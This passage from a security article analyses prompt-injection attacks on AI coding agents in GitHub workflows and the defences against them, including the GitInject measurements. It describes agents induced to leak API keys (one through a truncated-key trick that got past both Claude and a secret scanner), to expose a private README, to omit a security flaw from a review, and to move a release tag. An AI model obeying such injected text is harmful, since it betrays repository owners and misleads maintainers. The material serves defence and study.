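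CodeAnt tested version 1.0.185. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 (high), and Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August. The attack also needs a workflow that a label triggers and that can write to the repository, a task that depends on the comments, and good timing. Labelling bots can often post comments too, so an attacker who controlled one could probably do what the triage collaborator did.

Jha recommends keeping the identity of the original event throughout the run and refusing to continue if several events could match. Requiring the actor to match would have stopped this attack, but it would not distinguish between two events caused by the same account.

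#### Pinning code to a commit

Pull requests have the same problem, because their authors can push new code after someone approves them. GitHub recommends that workflows that run after an approval refer to a specific commit by its hash, not to a branch name, which may later point to different code.

The workflow also has to record the hash early enough. GitHub's `branch-deploy` action deploys a pull request after a maintainer approves it in a comment. According to GitHub Security Lab, the action looked up the latest commit only after the comment, so when it accepted deployments from forks, an attacker could push another commit before the lookup. The action compared the time of the comment with the date of the commit to catch this, but whoever makes a commit can choose its date.

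Pinning the input has only a minor drawback for a single run. If someone posts a correction a minute later, the agent may miss it, and a maintainer then has to start the run again. Pinning guarantees only that the agent reads the version that passed the check, so it doesn't protect against the contact-form ticket, which was hostile from the beginning.

### Giving the agent less power

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The example company's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' messages, holds a deployment key and sends replies by email. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft of the key.

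A team can give the agent a read-only token and keep secrets out of any job that reads outside text. When the agent needs to change something, it can write a proposal for a second job, which has the write token but no model. The second job checks the proposal with ordinary code before carrying it out. If the agent labels issues, the second job might accept only labels from a fixed list, and only for the issue that started the run. The agent can still choose the wrong label, but it cannot push code.

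These limits have to cover every route to what they protect. Microsoft found one that Anthropic had missed in the Claude action. When a workflow let people without write access start Claude, the action ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from the commands' environment. But Claude's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, which still had the secrets. Microsoft's researchers used the tool to read the program's environment, including the workflow's Anthropic API key.

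The researchers disguised the request as a compliance review and asked Claude to leave off the beginning of the key. Claude then didn't recognise the key as a secret it should withhold, and neither did GitHub's scanner, which normally removes keys from logs. An attacker could restore the missing characters, since all such keys begin the same way.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by stopping the file-reading tool from opening several sensitive system files. This blocks the known attack, but the protection depends on Anthropic having listed the right files. A stronger design would keep the key in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests to the model, so none of the agent's tools could reach it.

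#### Leaks through permitted comments

Limiting what an agent can write does not protect the data it can read. Levi's *GitLost* describes a July 2026 attack on a workflow built with GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The agent could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers opened a public issue that posed as a request from a sales executive. An automation then assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent's only output in the attack was a public comment containing the contents of a private repository's README. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them.

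The attack is close to the two-deputy pattern, since an outsider wrote the text and an automation caused the event that started the agent. A second job that checked the agent's proposed writes might not have stopped it, because the agent was allowed to comment on that issue. The job could search comments for text that looks like a key, but a private README looks like any other document. Microsoft's altered key shows that searching for keys is also unreliable. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have stopped the leak, but the agent could not then answer questions that involve other repositories.

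The example company could split the work between two agents. The first would read contact-form messages but have no access to code or keys. It would report only a category and a product name, each chosen from a fixed list. The second would have the key but would never see the message. A summary in the first agent's own words might let the stranger influence the second agent. The fixed lists prevent that, but they leave out details that could help with the repair.

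### What GitInject measured

The best measurements of these limits come from GitInject, a test framework by Isbarov and colleagues. For each run, it creates a new GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits an attack as an outside contributor would, checks the result, and deletes the repository. The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They left the published workflows unchanged except for Google's, which they switched to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks could reach its secrets.

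The team compared results from GitHub itself with those from three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen succeeded on GitHub. The best simulator missed 10 of these, and the other two missed all of them. The simulators did not reproduce details such as where GitHub's runner stores its credentials.

Fifteen of 23 attack-workflow pairings succeeded against at least one model, and agents from all four providers were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Credential theft worked in 5 of 10 pairings, manipulating a code review in 5 of 6, and getting the agent to list private repositories in 1 of 3. Running up the owner's bill worked in all 4, including against newer models, because the attacker only asks the agent to do a lot of work. Each pull request used in this attack cost the owner about $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7.

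The team then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not store the GitHub token with the copied code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Remove shell tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the copied code | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
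| All three of the above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Refuse authors outside a trusted list | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, plus the trusted list | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first defence is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, which had no downside in these tests. By default, GitHub's checkout component saves the job's token in a file beside the code, where the agent can read it. The setting stops the component from saving the token, but it does not protect other secrets, such as the key for the model.

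Removing tools did not protect the reviews from manipulation. In one attack, a pull request added code with a subtle security flaw, along with a `CLAUDE.md` file saying that another team reviews code of that kind. Claude then failed to mention the flaw, which it had reported when the file was absent. The advisory setting, which limits the agent to commenting, kept it from merging the change by itself but stopped none of the attacks, because a review that omits a flaw can still mislead a maintainer.

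#### What carries over to compromised bots

GitInject tests attacks from outside contributors, not compromised bots, so some of its results understate the risk from an approved bot. The trusted list blocked all nine attacks because each came from someone not on it, but it would let through the same pull requests from a listed bot. The result for the combined defenses without the list is therefore a better estimate for a bot. In that test, an attacker could still manipulate a review through the pull request's description and run up the bill.

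A stolen bot may also have powers that an outsider lacks. The researchers tested an attack on a workflow in which Claude repairs failed builds. A pull request added a test whose error message contained instructions disguised as deployment steps, and Claude read the message in the build log. When the researchers ran the attack from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. The workflow never started when they used an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow's condition needs.

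The team dropped this attack because it requires permission to push to the repository. Renovate and many in-house bots have that permission. If the repair workflow admits such a bot, a thief who controls it may be able to carry out the attack that an outsider could not. The defences should work much the same way whoever sends the text, since no sender can steal a secret that the workflow doesn't hold, but the attack rates are weak evidence about bots that can push code.

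### Requiring a person's approval

GitHub can hold a workflow run from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts, so the attack can't steal a secret or run up a bill, but the contributor also gets no automatic review. If the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different kind of service and give it no success rate.

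A trusted person's approval of a run does not make the material it loads safe. Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* (2026) reports a flaw in the Claude action that let a privileged user start a run that loaded an outsider's configuration and exposed the workflow's secrets. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.78. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) describes a related flaw in versions before 1.0.74, where the action read a tool-server configuration file from the pull request's branch. A maintainer who wanted Claude to review the change might not have realised that starting the review would also run the outsider's setup.

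Teams can instead ask for approval after the agent has done its work. The agent can prepare a fix overnight, and an engineer can decide in the morning whether to merge it. This keeps most of the benefit of overnight repair, and judging a finished change is easier than guessing what a ticket might make an agent do. But approval at that stage comes too late to stop the agent from leaking a secret during the run, so its access still needs to be limited. The approach also relies on the engineer examining the change, which may be less likely if another agent has already marked it as safe.

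#### What an approval covers

An approval can also cover less than the reviewer thinks. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied approvals that record a single file, such as a deployment workflow, when the run also reads other files. Across the history of 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of them (about 55%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file would not have detected the change. These were ordinary edits, but an attacker could use the same gap. In one demonstration, changing one line in a separate configuration file removed the human approval required for high-risk changes.

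Approving a whole commit and running exactly that commit closes the gap. But any later edit, even to an unrelated file, ends the approval, so this doesn't suit permission that a team wants to leave in place for weeks. Hossen instead proposes recording every file the run reads and asking for approval again only when one of them changes. In the repositories studied, this would have required a new approval for about one commit in ten.

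Listing the files is the hard part. When Hossen had Codex and Claude Code do this, their lists included every relevant file in the workspace in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three runs, the list omitted all the files that defined a cloud deployment, and nothing in the record showed that anything was missing. Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from the deployment tool or a declared manifest, and treating the agent's list only as a suggestion.

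A reviewer may read a bot's settings carefully before adding its name to an allowlist, but the name stays the same if someone later connects the bot to a contact form, so the approval still applies. A company could record a fingerprint of the settings with the allowlist entry and suspend the bot's access whenever they change. That would work for an in-house bot whose settings are in a file, but not for an outside service that can change its behaviour without telling its customers.
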